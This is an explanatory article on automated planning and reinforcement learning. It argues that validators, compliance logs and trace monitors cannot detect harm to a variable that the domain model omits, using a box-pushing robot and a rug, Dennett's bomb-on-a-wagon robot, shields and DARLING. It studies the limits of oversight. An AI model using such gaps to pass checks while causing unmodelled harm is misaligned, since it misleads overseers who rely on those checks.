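# False assurance from faithful execution of an incomplete plan

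## Plans, planning models and what it means to follow a plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A planning program searches a domain model, a formal description of the possible states, the available actions, and what each action requires and changes. A second program can then check the plan against the same model before any machine moves. False assurance from faithful execution occurs when the model lacks the feature of the situation that matters. An agent carries out the checked plan exactly, harm follows, and the people in charge conclude from the record of perfect compliance that the agent is safe.

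An accident at a chess tournament in Moscow in July 2022 roughly illustrates the faithful execution of an incomplete plan. A robot took one of a seven-year-old boy's pieces, the boy made his own move, and the robot grabbed his finger and broke it, according to the BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open*. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the machine had played many earlier matches without incident. *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) reports that he also said the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws. Ryan Calo, a professor at the University of Washington, told Michigan Public (2022) that he thought the robot was going for a chess piece and got the boy's hand instead. Calo was working from press accounts, and the robot's software may have worked differently. If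 he is right, the chess move was fine, but a description of the board in squares and pieces does not include a hand. Many matches without incident are weak evidence about what happens when a hand is there.

### Fluents, actions and goals

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, write a planning problem as ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain model, I the initial state and G the goal. The domain model consists of a set F of fluents, facts that can become true or false as the agent acts, and a set A of actions. A state is the set of fluents that are true in it, so a model with |F| fluents has 2^|F| possible states. Each action has preconditions (fluents that must be true before the agent can take it), add effects (fluents it makes true) and delete effects (fluents it makes false). The goal is usually partial, meaning that any state containing all the goal's fluents satisfies it.

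This way of describing actions goes back to STRIPS (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a problem-solving program designed for a robot that moved around rooms and pushed things. Most planning researchers now write their models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee drew up for a 1998 planning competition. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) intended it to express the "physics" of a domain, without any advice on how to find a plan. A PDDL description has two files: a domain file with the types of object, the predicates (the relations from which fluents are built) and the actions, and a task file with the particular objects, the initial state and the goal.

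### The box-pushing task

An example task takes place in a room divided into eight cells, with A1 to A4 along one wall and B1 to B4 beside them, so that A1 touches B1 and A2. A box stands in A1, a robot stands in B1, and a rug lies on A2 and A3. The goal is to have the box in A4. The task adapts one from *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), where an agent must push a box to its destination as quickly as possible and dirties a rug that its model leaves out.

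The domain model has one fluent for the robot being in each cell and one for the box being in each cell, sixteen in all. That allows 65,536 states on paper, of which only 64 put the robot and the box in exactly one cell each. There is no fluent for the rug. The robot can *go* from a cell to a neighbouring one, or *push* the box from the cell they share into a neighbouring one. In PDDL the push action looks like this:

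```
(:action push
  :parameters (?x ?y - cell)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?x) (box-at ?x)
                     (next-to ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?y) (box-at ?y)
               (not (robot-at ?x)) (not (box-at ?x))))
```

Apart from the requirement that the cells touch, this is Nilsson and Fikes's push operator, which also requires the robot and the object to be in the same place before a push. A cell is a patch of floor large enough for both. Other versions are stricter. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), the agent pushes a box by stepping onto its tile, which moves the box one tile further if the next tile is empty. The simpler rule is enough here.

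Two plans matter:

- **Four moves:** go(B1, A1), push(A1, A2), push(A2, A3), push(A3, A4).
- **Six moves:** go(B1, A1), push(A1, B1), push(B1, B2), push(B2, B3), push(B3, B4), push(B4, A4).

### What a validator does

A validator is a program that takes a domain model, a task and a plan, and simulates the plan on paper. It begins with the initial state. For each action in turn it checks that the preconditions are true in the current state, and if they are, it removes the delete effects and puts in the add effects. In symbols, the state after taking action *a* in state *s* is

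(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), if pre(a) ⊆ s,

and undefined otherwise. When the actions run out, the validator checks whether the final state contains the goal. For the four-move plan the run goes as follows.

| Step | Action | Fluents required, all true | Robot afterwards | Box afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | B1 | A1 |
| 1 | go(B1, A1) | robot-at B1 | A1 | A1 |
| 2 | push(A1, A2) | robot-at A1, box-at A1 | A2 | A2 |
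| 3 | push(A2, A3) | robot-at A2, box-at A2 | A3 | A3 |
| 4 | push(A3, A4) | robot-at A3, box-at A3 | A4 | A4 |

The final state contains box-at A4, so the plan is valid. Without the opening *go*, the validator would reject the plan at the first push, because the robot would still be in B1 and the push requires it to be in A1. The six-move plan is also valid. Since a plan is either valid or not, a planner that prefers one of these two chooses by cost. If every move costs the same, the four-move plan is optimal, because the box needs at least three pushes and the robot must first move to reach it.

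Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first developed VAL, the best-known validator, to check the several thousand plans that entrants produced in an international planning competition. They call a plan executable if every action's preconditions hold when it is due to run, and valid if the plan also ends in a state that satisfies the goal. They also wanted VAL to help human planners, for instance in space operations, so it shows where a flawed plan fails and how it might be repaired.

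Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found cases in which VAL accepted faulty plans, and they built a replacement whose correctness they proved in a theorem prover. The proof establishes that the replacement follows the formal meaning of PDDL, but not that a given PDDL file describes the room properly. Even a perfect validator would therefore pass the four-move plan.

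Renaming everything in the model shows how little validation depends on the room. If box-at becomes "q7" and push becomes "zz", the same plans remain valid. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced all the names in 360 planning tasks with random strings. This cannot change the results of conventional planners. Language models do rely on the names, though less than they used to: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the ordinary names and 231 with the random ones, while the strongest conventional planner solved 234. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found a steeper drop in the model they tested on block-stacking problems, from 67.5% valid plans to 40.0%, although the renaming left every optimal plan intact. The connection between "box-at" and an actual box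 is made by the people who wrote the planning model and the engineers who wired up the robot, and a validator has no access to it.

Language models now draft domain models too. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark for turning plain-language descriptions into PDDL, in which a planner verifies that the result executes. This check would not catch a draft of the box-pushing task that left out the rug, because the draft would still execute.

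### Whatever an action does not mention stays the same

Step 2 in the table depends on the box still being in A1 after the robot goes there from B1, but step 1 doesn't specify that the box stays put. The *go* action has no effect on the box, so the validator carries the box's position forward unchanged.

The assumption that an action changes only what its description mentions is a convention, introduced for a practical reason. Cordell Green's earlier system described actions in pure logic and required a programmer to write a special axiom for every relation that an action left alone, such as the rule that objects stay put when the robot walks. Repeatedly proving that these relations still held took a great deal of computing. Researchers call the underlying difficulty the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes chose to name only the relations that an operator affects and "to assume that the unnamed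 relations remain valid". PDDL inherited this rule, so a predicate that an action's effects do not mention keeps its truth value.

The convention works well as long as the model lists each action's effects correctly, but it covers only predicates that the model contains. The domain model has no predicate for the state of the rug, so it doesn't predict whether the rug gets dirty or stays clean. Someone who reads the four-move plan and concludes that nothing in the room will change except the robot and the box is applying the convention to facts the model doesn't represent. The mistake is easy to make because the same inference is sound for the predicates in the model.

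### Four separate claims

When a plan goes through and the robot stops, people are apt to say that it worked. That can mean any of four things:

- The plan is valid in the domain model.
- The agent followed the plan.
- The goal came true in the world.
- Nothing else came to harm.

A validator can check whether a plan is valid without running a robot. Checking whether the agent followed the plan requires comparing the plan with a log of what the agent did, and there are several formulas for scoring the match. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the actions had their intended effects. Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an operator, which changes the model during planning, from the routine that drives the robot. A log containing push(A3, A4) shows that the routine ran, but the box may still be in A3 if the wheels slipped.

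So a camera or a person has to check whether the goal came true. It can also come true without the plan, for example if a passer-by carries the box to A4. According to Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, planning relies on the model being faithful enough that executing the plan from the real starting situation achieves the goal. Engineers have long known that this condition can fail, and since the early 1970s they have built monitors that detect when execution goes off course.

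The worked example in the original STRIPS note shows, apparently by accident, the gap between model and world. The robot has to get object B to place k and object C away from place c. The program's solution is to push C to place b, where B is, and then push B from b to k, so both objects are at b for one step. The model has a rule against one object being in two places, but no rule about two objects being in one place. Whether B and C would collide depends on the size of b, for which the model has no fluent.

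Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change in the real world that executing the plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly ask for. Such side effects are common and mostly harmless. For example, the robot ends up in A4, which nobody requested. A model can predict some side effects, and the goal can then rule them out. In an example from the PDDL manual, someone wants a briefcase at the office but wants the paycheck inside it to stay at home. The model specifies that moving the briefcase moves its contents, so the goal can require the paycheck to be at home, and a validator will reject any plan that leaves it at the office. The goal of the box-pushing task cannot require the rug to be clean until somebody adds a fluent for the rug to the model.

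Success at the task also offers little reassurance about harm. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, note that harmful side effects often don't prevent the agent from completing its assigned task, and that designers find this kind hard to spot in advance. Planning research has had little occasion to work on the problem. According to Klassen and colleagues, the standard competition benchmarks assume that the state descriptions are complete and that the goals contain everything anyone wants. Nothing exists outside the model in a benchmark, so a plan only needs to be valid.

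### Agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to do by trial and error. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, lands in a new state and receives a numerical reward. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, and training pushes the policy towards a higher expected total reward. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein write the value of following policy π from state *s* as V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′), where R is the reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value is therefore the reward now plus the expected value of what comes after. Suppose the box-pushing robot receives −1 for every move until the box is in A4. The four-move route is then worth −4 and the six-move route −6, and a robot that learns well will take the shorter one. A reward can be incomplete in the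 same way as a planning goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) discuss a robot that moves a box across a room with a vase in the way, and argue that a reward for doing the task often omits the common-sense constraints that the designer had in mind.

### The overseer

The overseer is the person or organisation that approves plans beforehand or judges from records afterwards whether an agent is safe. In a warehouse, this might be a safety manager who is responsible for forty robots and has no time to watch any of them work. The overseer typically has the domain model, the plan, the validator's result and the log of actions, perhaps summarised as a compliance score.

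How much an overseer can judge depends on what else comes with those records. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's set-up, the human also works from samples of the agent's behaviour, but shares a map of the environment with the agent and is usually the person who uses the space. That person can trace the robot's path on the map, see that it crosses the rug, and move the rug. A safety manager who receives only the log sees push(A1, A2), push(A2, A3), which would be the same whether the floor was bare or carpeted.

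## How a variable missing from the model lets harm pass every check

The box-pushing robot carries out the shorter, four-move plan, and the box leaves a trail of dirt on the rug. The plan was valid, the log matches it move for move, and a camera pointed at A4 shows the box there. The six-move route would have kept the rug clean, but the domain model has no variable for dirt on the rug, so it gives no reason to prefer that route.

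Suppose someone had put a protective sheet over the rug the evening before. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein studied changes like this one, using a robot whose state consists of its two coordinates and whether it is pushing the box. They proved that the robot keeps following the same policy if a person changes only features the policy does not depend on. Of the 24 changes to the room in their simulations, such as covering the rug, removing it or moving a vase into a corner, only blocking access to the rug and the vase altered the policy. They saw this as a benefit to users, who can protect a rug without touching the robot's software. But the log is the same with or without the sheet, so someone who has only the log can't tell whether the rug was covered.

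### The same-trace argument

The problem extends beyond rugs. Let W be the set of real situations in full detail, and let S be the set of states in the domain model. A map o sends each situation w to a model state o(w), which lists only the model's fluents that are true in w. The room with the bare rug and the room with the covered rug have the same model state.

A run is a sequence w₀, a₁, w₁, …, aₙ, wₙ of real situations wᵢ and actions aᵢ. Applying o to each situation leaves the run's trace, o(w₀), a₁, o(w₁), …, aₙ, o(wₙ). This definition assumes a perfect sensor for every fluent in the model, so a trace contains more information than the many logs that record only actions. A check is any rule that takes a trace and returns "safe" or "harmful".

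If two runs have the same trace but only one contains harm, every check is wrong about at least one of them.

**Proof.** The check receives the same input in both runs, so it gives the same verdict. Only one run contains the harm, so that verdict is wrong for one of them.

Randomness doesn't help, because a randomized check still has the same chance of each verdict for both runs. Running ten different checks doesn't help either if they all read the same trace. A validator has even less information, because it has no access to a run.

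Such pairs of runs exist whenever three things are true. Two real situations have the same model state at the outset. The omitted feature in which they differ has no influence on how actions change the modelled fluents. And that feature decides whether the actions do harm. Write next(w, a) for the real situation after action *a* in situation *w*. Having no influence on the modelled fluents then means that

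if o(w) = o(w′), then o(next(w, a)) = o(next(w′, a)).

The two traces agree at the start. If they agree after some number of actions, they also agree after one more, so they agree after every action.

If a domain model predicts its own fluents without error, the next model state depends only on the current one and the action, so an omitted feature cannot affect the trace. Improving the model's predictions about the box therefore does not help reveal that the rug is missing from the model. A model that often gets the box wrong at least produces unexpected results that someone can investigate.

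*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the same structure in its definition of a negative side effect. It writes the probability of a side effect as N(ζ, E), where ζ is the agent's trajectory of states and actions and E is the environment. For the four-move trajectory, N is 1 with the bare rug and 0 with the covered one, so someone who knows only ζ can't determine N.

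The proof does not depend on how bad the harm is. A dirty rug is a minor harm, and in a survey by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, about 77% of 180 respondents were willing to tolerate side effects from a household robot, such as water sprayed on a wall during floor cleaning. But the proof would still hold if the box were leaking a toxic solvent.

### What correlation can recover

The main objection is that omitted variables usually correlate with some modelled variables, so a trace contains some information about them.

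Suppose half of a company's rooms have a rug on A2 and A3. The robot starts from B1 in 60% of runs in rooms with a rug and in 40% of runs in rooms without one, perhaps because the older rooms have their charging points elsewhere. It starts all other runs from B2. By Bayes' rule, a trace that begins in B1 raises the probability of a soiled rug from 50% to 60%. A check that flags every run from B1 would catch 60% of the soiled rugs, but it would also flag 40% of the harmless runs.

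The objection is correct but limited, and the argument needs to be restated in probabilities. Let δ be the largest difference, over all sets of traces, between the probability that a harmful run's trace falls in the set and the probability that a harmless run's trace does. A check for harm flags the runs whose traces fall in some set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most δ. In the example, δ is 0.2, and flagging the runs from B1 achieves that difference. The previous argument, in which the traces were identical, is the case where δ is 0 and no check does better than chance.

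*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a related limit for mechanisms that admit or refuse an agent's actions while it runs. The theorem covers every admission rule, because its proof uses only how close two distributions of observations are. If observations partly distinguish two situations, the limit relaxes only in proportion to how well they do so. In one worked instance, a probing budget of T helps by at most a factor of √T, and if no probe separates the two situations, they remain indistinguishable (δ = 0) for any budget. For example, watching the robot cross the rug ten thousand times doesn't help if nothing it records depends on the rug.

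The theorem allows safe operation without resolving the ambiguity. Designers can show in advance that the dangerous situation won't arise, or the system can permit only actions that are acceptable in both situations. The six-move route is acceptable with or without a rug, but somebody still has to suspect that there might be a rug before choosing that route.

Sometimes an observer can infer a hidden fact with certainty. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a system in which an error is invisible, but a recovery signal always accompanies it and a different signal appears if there is no error. An observer who sees the recovery signal therefore knows that the error has occurred. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) similarly notes that a monitor can indirectly check an unobservable physical quantity if it is related to an observable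 one. When a sensor is accurate to within a known margin, the monitor has to determine whether at least one behaviour that could have produced the readings also fits the model.

Both methods depend on a written description of how the hidden quantity relates to the visible one. The observer in the lecture notes has a diagram of the system that includes the error, so the error is unobserved but not omitted. When a variable is omitted, checking whether some acceptable behaviour fits the record gives false assurance, because the four-move log is consistent with a bare floor.

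An engineer could instead learn the relation from past runs. Someone would have to label the runs in which harm occurred, using information from outside the trace, and the data would need features that separate harmful runs from harmless ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested what happens without such features. Their box-pushing agent learned from feedback about where pushing does damage, with a penalty of 10 on one type of surface, 5 on another and none elsewhere. When they left the surface type out of the agent's representation, the agent could learn only from whether it was pushing the box. The same input then came with conflicting penalties, and the agent became worse at avoiding damage. Any method can at best average the penalties in such data, which makes pushing look moderately bad everywhere.

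In a single room where the rug never moves, the robot's position would show exactly when it was on the rug, and a check trained on labelled runs could rely on that position. If someone then moved the rug to B2, the check would still flag A2 and A3.

### Kinds of gap

Models also omit things other than fluents. In the table below, a monitor is a program that senses the model's fluents after each action and compares them with the model's predictions.

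| Gap | Example | What a monitor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| No fluent for the harm | The rug gets dirty | Nothing, unless the harm disturbs a modelled fluent |
| Missing effect on a known fluent | Pulling a wagon also moves a bomb that is on it | The bomb's new location, once it has moved |
| Missing condition | The boat has no oars | The boat has not crossed the river |
| Other agents | A truck's oil blocks an animal's path | The oil, if the model has a fluent for it, but not whose plans it spoils |
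| Harm in the model but not in the goal | The model predicts the oil and the goal ignores it | The oil, and a planner could list it before the truck moves |

The wagon comes from a thought experiment in *Cognitive Wheels*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 plans an action called PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t), carries it out, and gets the battery out of the room before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but does not realise that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

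Dennett traces this mistake to the STRIPS convention that unmentioned facts stay the same. The PDDL manual includes a clause that moves a paycheck along with the briefcase holding it, but R1 had no similar clause for wagons.

R1's designers respond by building R1D1, which works out the implications of its plans before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon would not change the colour of the walls and has begun a proof about how often the wheels would turn. Their next robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it also runs out of time because it sits outside the room listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

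Dennett asks how any thinker finds the few facts that matter among everything it knows. R1D1 had a belief about the bomb, so with enough time it would presumably have considered the bomb. The box-pushing robot has a different problem, because its model includes boxes and cells but not the rug, and it would never consider the rug however long it reasoned.

Researchers disagreed about what to call R1's trouble. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, John McCarthy (1985) wanted to keep "frame problem", a term he had helped to coin, for the narrow difficulty of stating what actions leave unchanged. He liked Drew McDermott's name, the "prediction problem", for the wider difficulty of stating what actions bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the narrow problem is more or less solved, while philosophers still argue about the wider one.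 The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates the cup's location but not that of a spoon resting in it. The example raises the question of how the robot could ever establish that it had revised every belief its action affected. A sensor that tracks spoons would settle the matter for spoons, but only just after the event. A similar sensor would help with a bomb only if the fuse left enough time to respond.

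#### Missing conditions

Dennett also quotes McCarthy's version of an old puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. A difficult student objects to the standard solution because the boat might leak or have no oars. No puzzle or domain model can list every such condition. But a monitor will usually detect this kind of omission, because the boat will still be on the wrong bank.

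A condition is harder to catch when it affects whether harm occurs but not whether the task succeeds. Driving fast gets a car to its destination whether or not there is a puddle with a pedestrian beside it. If the model has no fluent for puddles, splashing the pedestrian passes every check, as in the rug example.

Sometimes the model lacks memory. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, consider a user who tolerates occasional splashes but not frequent ones. In one version of their example, driving fast through puddles with nobody nearby becomes a mild side effect once it makes up more than a quarter of the trip. The car's state doesn't count splashes, so a monitor that judges each step separately would find nothing wrong. A monitor that read the whole trace could count them itself if the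 trace recorded speed and puddles. The same-trace argument doesn't apply here, because trips with many splashes and trips with few leave different traces.

#### Other agents and silent goals

Classical planning assumes that nobody else acts while the plan runs. That assumption did not hold for the boy at the Moscow chess tournament. A plan can also harm others after it finishes. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that ends up holding a screwdriver. This may be fine for the robot's goal, but it leaves everyone else who needs the screwdriver worse off. A monitor can register where the screwdriver is, but whether that is harmful depends on what other people were hoping to do, which a list of fluents doesn't normally include.

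The paper's main example is a truck that leaks oil onto every cell it touches on its way to a factory. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route makes all three goals unreachable. The truck can also clean up to three cells, and with a better plan it blocks only one of the goals. The model includes the oil and its effect on the animals. They are missing only from the truck's goal, which is to be at the factory.

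This kind of harm is the easiest to find, because the plan and the model already contain it. Klassen and colleagues define a fluent side effect as a fluent whose truth value differs between the start and the end of the plan although the goal did not require the change. A short program could list these side effects for an overseer to read before the plan runs.

Telling the planner to minimise fluent side effects would not have protected the rug. The four-move plan has three such effects: the robot is now in A4, it is no longer in B1, and the box is no longer in A1. The six-move plan ends in the same model state, so it has the same three, and the planner would rank the two plans equally even though only one of them spares the rug.

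### Six ways to leave something out of a goal

The same gaps look different to the person who writes the goal. In their position paper on learned planning models, Klassen and colleagues describe six situations in which that person may leave out something that matters:

- The model agrees with the world, but the person doesn't realise that a side effect is possible. Someone tells a robot to move and doesn't think of the vase in its path.
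- The person understands both the world and the model but is wrong about how they connect, for example about how little an object has to be before the fluent *small* applies to it.
- The person doesn't know all the fluents in the model, and so can't use them to write down everything they want.
- The model has no vocabulary for the side effect. Even someone who sees it coming can't directly make avoiding it part of the goal.
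- The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on this.
- The person expects the system to fill in common sense, such as not injuring people, in the way that a human assistant would.

The model's vocabulary has no term for the rug. A person who knew about the rug could work around this by banning pushes into A2 and A3, which in effect adds the rug to the model. However, the ban would be out of date as soon as the rug moved.

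R1's model wrongly showed the bomb staying behind, so a better goal would not have saved R1. Even if the designers had required the bomb to remain in the room, a validator would have simulated PULLOUT, left the bomb's location unchanged as the convention requires, and passed the plan. Klassen and colleagues observe more generally that when a model is inaccurate, a plan can cause a side effect in the world even if the goal forbids it.

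In the remaining situations, the model may be good but the goal may list too few conditions. A list of predicted changes might then prompt the person to mention what they had forgotten or taken for granted. It would not help someone who misunderstands the fluents, because they would misread the list too.

These categories matter more as people stop writing models by hand. Klassen and colleagues point out that when one person builds the domain model and the goal together, the two usually fit, and modelling may force that person to think about vases. Someone who receives a model learned from data hasn't done that thinking and may not know what many of the fluents mean. But a learned model intended for general use could have a very large vocabulary, which might include the state of the rug even though nobody asked for it.

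Expanding the model's vocabulary would let a program list harms that the goal doesn't mention and that no check of the trace could otherwise find. For that reason, Klassen and colleagues want researchers to learn more of an action's effects than any one objective requires. They also suggest monitors that track side effects during execution, as well as whether the goal is still achievable. Such a monitor could detect only side effects that the model's vocabulary can describe.

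### Harm that leaves the task unhindered

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* classifies side effects by seven properties, regardless of why the model missed them. The properties are how severe the side effects are, whether anyone can reverse them, whether the agent can avoid them while doing its task, how often they occur, whether they occur every time the conditions are right, whether the agent can observe them, and whether they prevent the agent from completing the task (exclusivity).

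By this classification, the dirty rug is fairly mild. A cleaner can reverse the damage, though the robot can't. The damage is avoidable because the robot could take the six-move route, but it would be unavoidable if carpet covered the whole floor. It happens every time the robot pushes the box across the rug, so its frequency depends on how many rooms have rugs. The robot doesn't observe the damage, which doesn't interfere with the task.

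Observation alone would not be enough. A robot may detect the scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that anyone minds. A camera pointed at the rug would give the model a new fluent, but the next four-move plan would still be valid until someone put the rug into the goal or added a penalty for dirtying it.

Exclusivity matters most for false assurance, because a side effect that stops the agent is easy to notice. When self-driving cars came to Boston, the local seagulls stood in the road and refused to move. The cars were programmed not to run into obstacles, so they stopped and waited. They lacked the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds. Anyone could see that the cars weren't moving, and the developers later added that knowledge. If the cars had instead been disturbing nests beside the road, they would have arrived on time and nobody at the company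 would have had a reason to look.

When a feature missing from the model hinders the task, it changes a fluent that the model includes, such as the car's position, so it shows up in the trace. A missing feature that doesn't affect the task may leave no sign in the trace. Checking whether the goal was achieved won't reveal it either, because the goal is achieved.

Ordinary debugging probably makes the imbalance worse over time. McCarthy wrote that STRIPS-style programs work, when they do, because people have debugged the collection of facts they contain. People debug the problems they notice, and in a deployed robot those are mostly failed tasks. An engineer traces each failure to an omission and repairs it. Omissions that never cause a failure remain, so after years of successful use a domain model has probably lost most of the gaps that stop robots but kept many of the others. The people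 who use the room may complain about the rug, but they notice the problem by looking at the floor, not from the robot's checks.

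## What restricting a learning agent to planned actions controls

A learning agent acts in the real room, rug included, so its experience could in principle make up for what the domain model leaves out. But trial and error is slow, and a robot can break things while it learns. Some designers therefore use a plan-restricted agent, which experiments only with actions that appear in acceptable plans. This prevents some kinds of harm but not others, depending on how the designers choose the permitted actions and what the reward measures.

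### Learning inside a set of plans

Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016), in *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, introduced a method called DARLING. It needs a domain model and a map o from real states to model states, as in the same-trace argument. The map must meet one condition: if the model allows an action in some model state, the robot must be able to attempt it in every real state that maps there. The condition says nothing about what else the action might do. The method then works as follows:

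1. A planner finds the length l of the shortest plan and generates every plan of length up to μ × l, where μ is a number the designer picks, at least 1.
2. A filter discards redundant plans. A plan is redundant if cutting out some unbroken run of its actions leaves a plan that is still valid.
3. The program merges the remaining plans into a partial policy, which gives each state a set of permitted actions instead of a single one. Action *a* is permitted in real state *s* if some remaining plan takes *a* in model state o(s).
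4. The agent learns by trial and error in the real environment, choosing only among permitted actions.

Leonetti and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 400 cells, in which an agent has to get from one cell to another past walls and a door. The shortest plan is ten moves north through the door. There are 71 plans of length 12 and none of length 11, and with μ = 1.5 the planner continues up to length 15. After filtering and merging, the agent can reach only 53 of the 400 cells, and only 106 of the original 1,526 combinations of cell and action remain. The agent then finds good behaviour much faster. Its reward averaged about −100 over its first five attempts, compared with −2,250 for an agent free to move over the whole grid.

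The method includes plans longer than the minimum because the model may be wrong about which plan is best. The model counts moves, and a longer plan may perform better in reality. An action is permitted based only on plan length in the model, so Leonetti and colleagues point out that the model may be arbitrarily wrong about how well plans perform in reality. This makes the method robust, but it also means that the harm an action does has no influence on whether it is permitted.

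The filter works well against harmful actions that don't help reach the goal. If the agent had an action called *paintwall*, the planner could insert it into a plan that was slightly longer than necessary and still reached the goal. The filter discards such plans for speed, since the learning phase would eventually drop the painting anyway, but this also keeps the agent from painting the wall.

In the box-pushing task, the shortest plan has four moves, so μ = 1.5 sets the limit at six. The six-move plan that avoids the rug is allowed because it meets this limit and isn't redundant, meaning that it fails if any of its moves is missing. With the box in A1, the robot may therefore push it either onto the rug at A2 or away from the rug to B1. With the earlier reward of −1 per move, the robot still learns to cross the rug, because the restriction allows the route around it but gives the robot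 no reason to take it.

### A robot in an office building

The main test of DARLING took place in a computer science building at the University of Texas at Austin, where a wheeled robot carried out three tasks over about two weeks. In one it had to drive to a room, and in the other two it had to find a particular person or confirm that the person wasn't in the building. The robot couldn't open doors, so it asked passers-by to open them.

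Planning alone often failed. A robot that always followed one of the shortest plans would stop at a closed door, ask for help, get none, and make a new plan that began with opening the same door. It could repeat this until the 15-minute limit ran out. An agent that relied on learning alone did worse, never completing the first phase of the navigation task in a 48-hour simulation of the building, because it could approach more than 20 doors from any corridor. The researchers didn't try this agent on the real robot.

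With DARLING, the robot never ran out of time on the navigation task. When looking for the first person, A, it learned after about 40 attempts to go straight to A's office. This took about two minutes, compared with almost ten for the planning robot. The second person, B, was often out or behind a closed door, and the planning robot usually failed to find him. The DARLING robot learned to go to A's office and ask A where B was, because A was reliably there.

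These results are good by the researchers' measure, which was time, but they also contain a small example of an omitted variable. The robot's model has fluents for which room a person is in and whether the person is in the building, but none for whether the person is busy. Every search for B now begins by interrupting A. Going to A's office and asking A a question are both planned, permitted actions, and A's annoyance would affect the robot's reward only if A stopped answering. Something similar happened with the students in the lab, who were eager to help at first but soon began to ignore the robot.

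### Restricting skills, rewards and risks

DARLING limits individual actions. Other methods intervene at different points.

In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Illanes, Yan and colleagues, the plan limits which skills an agent may use. Each skill is a small learned policy for bringing about one planned result, such as getting coffee. The plan may leave the order of some steps open, such as whether to fetch the coffee or the mail first. A controller learns which skill to start next, but it may choose only skills that advance the plan. A labelling function connects the plan to the environment by listing which facts used in planning hold in each low-level state. In an office grid and a grid based on the game Minecraft, this agent learned new tasks in very few steps, while less restricted agents needed up to ten times as many to reach comparable results. However,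 the plan does not restrict how the agent moves within a skill, so "get coffee" determines where the agent ends up but not what it walks over on the way.

A plan can also influence an agent without forbidding anything. Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025), in *Learning from Less*, describe a planner called Dylan that pays a bonus whenever the agent reaches the next state in the plan. If the agent reaches states out of order, it gets no bonus. In the basic version the bonus for the next planned state is

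max(λ − steps taken / steps allowed, 0),

where λ is a constant, and the program adds it to whatever reward the environment already provides. With λ = 1 and 100 steps allowed, a key picked up on step 20 earns 0.8 and one picked up on step 50 earns 0.5. The agent can still do anything at any time. The rules behind the plans came from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and people then checked and refined them.

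Shields start from a stated danger instead of a goal. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that computes the risk of every action in every state of a safety model. The risk is the probability that the agent will eventually violate a stated safety property if it takes the action and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. In each state, the shield hides every action whose risk exceeds a threshold δ. If all actions are too risky, it permits the least risky ones.

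In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. Shields with δ set to 0.01 and 0.001 kept it away from the lava almost entirely. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. They take this to show that doing well at a task does not imply safety.

A shield can therefore prevent a harm that the goal ignores, such as the leaking truck's oil, but only if somebody states that harm as a property. To keep the computation manageable, the designer builds the safety model by "retaining only those state features relevant to the specification". If the property is that the robot must never hit a person, a designer who follows this advice will leave out the rug on purpose, and the model will assign zero risk to pushing a box across it.

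| Method | What it excludes | What stays free | What has to be true for the model to fit the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING | Actions that appear in no short enough plan | The choice among the remaining actions, and the way the robot performs each one | Real states map to the right model states, and the planned actions are possible there |
| Plan-limited skills | Skills that do not advance the plan | Every movement within a skill | The labelling function recognises each planned fact |
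| Plan-following rewards | Nothing | Every action, though only planned progress earns the bonus | The environment reports the planned facts correctly, and the rules about them hold |
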